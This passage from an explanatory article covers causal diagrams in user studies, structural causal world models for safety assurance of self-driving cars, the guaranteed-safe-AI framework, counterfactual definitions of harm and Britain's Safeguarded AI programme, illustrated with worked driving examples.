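| Same topics, with extra variables | 54% | 75% | 63% | – | 59% |

The full diagrams were no more useful than having no diagram. Adding two variables to a small diagram removed most of its benefit, and the remaining gain over no diagram was not statistically significant. Highlighting the relevant part of a full diagram helped, which suggests that people's main difficulty was knowing where to look.

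The interface in the StarCraft II study avoided this difficulty by showing only the part of the graph relevant to each question. A program can do this when a user asks about a particular action, but it's harder when someone is auditing a whole model for errors and doesn't yet know what to ask. The small diagrams in Kleinberg and Marsh's experiments also pointed almost directly to the right answer, so they show the benefit of well-chosen information rather than of small graphs in general.

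People could use a small diagram even when its variables were unfamiliar. On questions about an invented dance contest between aliens, accuracy was 81% when people saw only the relevant part of the diagram and 63% when they saw all of it. Highlighting had no significant effect on these questions.

Familiar variables can also cause problems. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, found that people used causal information successfully with novel material, but that it could make their decisions worse when they already knew something about the topic. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, found the same effect among 337 people answering questions about weight, retirement savings and diabetes. Accuracy was 61.6% with no causal information, 53.5% with a written explanation and 50.1% with a diagram.

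The participants' comments suggest one reason. Among those who read the written version, people whose beliefs partly matched it did worse, perhaps because they struggled to reconcile it with those beliefs. This remains a hypothesis, since the study was exploratory and did not measure what participants knew.

The StarCraft II participants rated their experience of the game at only 2 out of 5 on average, so most probably had few beliefs about it that the explanations could contradict. By contrast, many passengers in a self-driving car are drivers and already have their own ideas about why a car changes lanes.

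## Stating safety requirements in a causal model of the operating environment

Before releasing a self-driving car, developers have to justify the belief that it will be safe enough wherever people use it. Engineers call this safety assurance. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model built for prediction usually lacks what this requires. Such a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but the developers also need to know how the risk changes if visibility drops or a sensor becomes less reliable, and when the car should stop operating.

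### The York proposal

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting this information in an SCM. The model covers environmental conditions, the context of use and the system's internal state. It combines causal dependencies with probabilities for whatever is uncertain and with symbolic constraints, which are rules a computer can check. Together these define the circumstances in which the system can operate safely.

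Car makers already write an operational design domain, which describes the roads, weather and other conditions a vehicle is meant for. A plain list of these conditions can exclude heavy rain without recording how rain leads to a crash. With a causal model, engineers can follow the arrows back from the crash and set a requirement at each step.

A small invented model shows how this works. A car meets an obstacle on the road, and distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second:

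- grip ← 0.7 on a dry road, 0.4 on a wet one
- recognition distance ← 0.5 × visibility with a clean lens, 0.3 × visibility with a dirty one
- stopping distance ← 0.5 × speed + speed² / (19.6 × grip)
- collision ← 1 if the stopping distance exceeds the recognition distance; otherwise 0

Suppose visibility is 100 metres and the lens is clean, so the car recognises the obstacle at 50 metres. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) it stops within 39 metres on a dry road but needs 61 on a wet one. The hazard therefore arises from both the rain, which reduces grip and so lengthens the stopping distance, and the limited recognition distance.

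The engineers can remove it by limiting the car to 65 km/h in these conditions or by requiring a camera that recognises obstacles at 61 metres. If they choose the speed limit, they also have to account for a dirty lens, which cuts the recognition distance to 30 metres and the safe speed to 49 km/h. The car must therefore either detect dirt on the lens or always assume it is there.

Zou and colleagues describe their method as suitable for any safety-critical domain, but they illustrate it only with autonomous driving. Their examples cover hazard analysis and the derivation of requirements. They say the model also provides a basis for verifying probabilistic guarantees and for monitoring during operation. Worked examples can show that engineers can express a hazard in such a model, but determining whether the resulting requirements prevent more accidents than existing methods would need a comparison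 on real systems.

Related work is also at an early stage. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) says the potential of causal modelling for writing requirements has not yet been fully explored. *Structural causal modeling and STPA for the risk analysis* (Riccardi, Compare and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining SCMs with STPA to analyse the risks of a hydrogen-powered rail system. STPA is an established method for identifying hazards in how a system is controlled.

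### Writing a requirement with "do"

A requirement for the car might limit the chance of a collision at a given speed:

P(collision | do(speed = 72 km/h)) ≤ 2%

The "do" matters because drivers choose their speed to suit the road. Suppose 20% of encounters with obstacles happen on wet roads, and drivers are going 72 km/h in 95% of dry encounters and 5% of wet ones. At that speed, they collide in 1% of dry encounters and 20% of wet ones.

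In the records, only 1.2% of encounters at 72 km/h end in a collision, because nearly all encounters at that speed happen on dry roads. A car that always drives at 72 km/h would collide in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8% of encounters. It would meet a requirement on P(collision | speed = 72 km/h), as estimated from the records, but not the requirement with "do".

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a wider plan for verifying AI systems against an explicit model of the world. It has three components:

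- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which supplies a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not.

In the driving example, the equations are the world model and the collision limit is the specification. The verifier would have to show that the software never lets the car exceed the safe speed for the current conditions. The software can be an unreadable neural network, as long as the verifier can show this.

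Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing alone inadequate for the most dangerous systems. If self-driving cars go a million miles without a failure, their failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. If other drivers get used to the cars and become more aggressive around them, the estimate may no longer hold.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if developers managed to build it:

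| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited |
| 4 | A model formally verified as a sound simplification of physical laws |
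| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Most learned simulators for robots and cars would be at level 1. The York models would reach level 3 if experts audited every part. A single system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

The case for readable models is that someone has to judge whether the world model is correct, since a proof is only as reliable as its premises. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which experts could read. They expect the main difficulty to be making the program's predictions accurate.

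### Harm as a counterfactual

A specification can also refer to what would have happened otherwise. In 2022 Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson defined the harm done by an action as the amount by which the outcome is worse than the outcome of a default action in the same circumstances. If action a led to outcome y, and U measures how good an outcome is, then

harm = Σ_y* P(the default would have led to y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

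The maximum keeps benefits in some cases from cancelling harm in others. Averaging over the outcomes of a gives its expected harm.

Suppose a car would hit an obstacle in 50 out of 100 emergencies if it stayed on course, which is the default. It could have one of two emergency systems:

| Per 100 emergencies | Braking | Swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 30 | 40 |
| Collisions that would have happened anyway | 20 | 10 |
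| New collisions caused | 0 | 10 |
| Total collisions | 20 | 20 |

If every collision counts as a loss of 1, the two systems have the same expected utility, but their expected harm is 0 for braking and 0.1 for swerving. Any limit on total collisions would therefore allow both systems or rule out both, whereas a limit of 0.01 on expected harm rules out only swerving. Richens, Beard and Thompson also let an agent weigh harm by subtracting a multiple of the expected harm from the expected utility. Any positive multiple would favour braking here.

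Trials could establish that collisions occur in 50% of emergencies without a system and 20% with one. These rates show only that the system causes new collisions in between 0% and 20% of emergencies, just as drug trials give only a range for the share of patients a drug kills. Anyone who certifies that a system meets the harm limit therefore relies on assumptions that trials cannot fully test.

Safeguarded AI, a British research programme directed by Nora Ammann, grew out of similar ideas. Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, includes an example specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". This could mean comparing two collision rates, which experiments can check. By that measure, both emergency systems are 30 percentage points better than doing nothing. It could also mean limiting new collisions,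 which would distinguish the two systems but depends on the part of the counterfactual that cannot be tested.

The default also needs to be chosen carefully. "Doing nothing" is a clear default for a doctor considering an optional treatment, but for a car moving at 72 km/h it could mean staying on course or coming to a stop, and these two defaults give different amounts of harm.

### Keeping several causal models

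Data often fit more than one causal model. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe-AI paper, argued that a cautious system should keep all the plausible models. If it picks only the best one, it may act confidently on a model that omits the danger.

Suppose a fleet's records show that cameras perform badly when their lens heaters are on. In model A, poor images cause the car to switch on the heater. In model B, the heater distorts the image. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, so records collected without intervening cannot distinguish them. An engineer proposes leaving the heaters on all the time. This is harmless under model A but causes a crash on 5% of trips under model B.

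If model A has a probability of 90%, a system that keeps only model A estimates the added risk at zero. A system that averages over both models estimates it at 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%. A more cautious system would use the worst plausible model and plan for 5%. Either 0.5% or 5% would justify testing a heater before changing the whole fleet.

The average comes from Bayesian inference, in which a model's probability is proportional to its initial probability times the probability it gives to the data. Calculating this exactly for every possible model takes far too much computation. Dalrymple and colleagues describe neural networks that learn to sample causal models roughly in proportion to their probabilities, and expect the approximation to improve with more training.

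Another problem besides computation is that the initial probabilities decide how cautious the system is, since more passive records would leave model B at 10% forever. The system also cannot keep every model that fits the data. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that rival models nearly always exist, and for any given action, someone could invent a model in which it leads to disaster. Bengio and colleagues later derived bounds on harm that use only sufficiently probable theories, but these bounds require the true theory to be among the candidates.

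### Whether a readable model can be accurate enough

The main objection to the plan is that the open world is too complicated for any model that people can read. Traffic, for example, includes human behaviour, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They note that a sufficiently good model of it would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

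One reply is to restrict the domain, since a shuttle on a fixed route meets far fewer situations than a car that can go anywhere. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems* (2024) also tries to make SCMs handle a changing number of vehicles. But restricting the domain helps little with general-purpose systems. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that general models that take text, images and other inputs have so many applications that they lack a defined operating domain, which has made their risks intractable to evaluate.

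Another reply is that the world model can include everything a pedestrian might do, rather than predict what they will do. The verifier must then show that the car is safe in every case. This keeps the model simple but makes the car more cautious. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb could be in the car's path within one second, and the car takes half a second to react. The car must either get past within that second or stop before reaching the pedestrian. With the grip values above and ignoring the car's length, one of these is always possible only if the car drives no faster than 25 km/h on a dry road, or 14 km/h on a wet one. A car that kept to these limits near every pedestrian would be safe in this respect, but perhaps too slow for people to want.

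Developers can also put a number on the model's error. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe in the model for n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues give the probability of safety in reality as at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee for that hour is 96.5%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of about one in 36 million. The formula is conservative, since many errors in the model would do no damage, but it shows how accurate the model has to be over long periods. The value of ε also needs a separate justification, which the proof does not provide.

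Dalrymple and colleagues give two more general answers. First, they argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This seems right about accuracy, but it leaves open whether people could read such a model, which might exist only in the system's activations. Second, they argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model merely makes these beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it gives less support to the further claim that safety probably cannot be ensured without an adequate model, since long experience can justify some confidence in a system that nobody can model well.

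### When a variable is missing

A proof about the invented car holds only for roads with a grip of 0.7 or 0.4, and the model doesn't include ice. On ice with a grip of 0.1, a car obeying the 65 km/h limit would need more than 170 metres to stop but would recognise the obstacle from only 50 metres away. It would crash even though the proof is valid.

More precise probabilities for rain and visibility would not fix this. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that better calibration cannot recover a hazard outside the possibilities a model represents. Keeping several models does not help either if they all omit ice. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, but a verifier that works inside the model cannot check whether the model meets this requirement.

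The usual remedy is to monitor the assumptions during operation. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* proposes checking whether current evidence still supports the premises of a safety argument. If not, the system should revise its model, gather more information, hand over the decision or decline to act. A separate safety filter can then accept, change or reject each proposed action.

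Monitoring works best when measurements reveal a broken assumption before it matters. For the car, a monitor could compare measured deceleration with the model's prediction. The car can brake at no more than about 1 m/s² on ice, compared with 3.9 m/s² on a wet road. But gentle braking at 0.5 m/s² would produce the same measurements on both surfaces, so the monitor might not detect a problem until the first emergency stop. A thermometer would give earlier warning, but only if somebody had thought of ice.

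### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, is funding the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed-safe-AI paper, launched the programme and later became its technical adviser. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Several of the York researchers received £460,000 from it to study the safety of frontier AI in simulated automated driving, according to the University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025).

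The organisers originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. They hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann writes that such agreement is now less likely to form in time, and that AI has advanced faster than they expected.

The programme has therefore changed its plans. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that ARIA cancelled a planned machine-learning team because general AI models would probably soon acquire the needed skills anyway. Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a planned second phase of physical and industrial applications will not go ahead, though existing first-phase projects will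 run to completion. Eight new projects, sharing £22 million, will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

Cybersecurity is an easier place to start, partly because a program's code already defines what the program does. A verifier still needs assumptions about the hardware and what an attacker can do, but it doesn't need equations for fog or pedestrians. The thesis treats physical systems such as car controllers and power grids as possible later applications.

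Ammann expects AI agents to produce far more proofs than people could review. People would then concentrate on the specifications and assumptions that the proofs take as given. The programme is funding tools to help with this, including some that show reviewers hidden assumptions and counterexamples.
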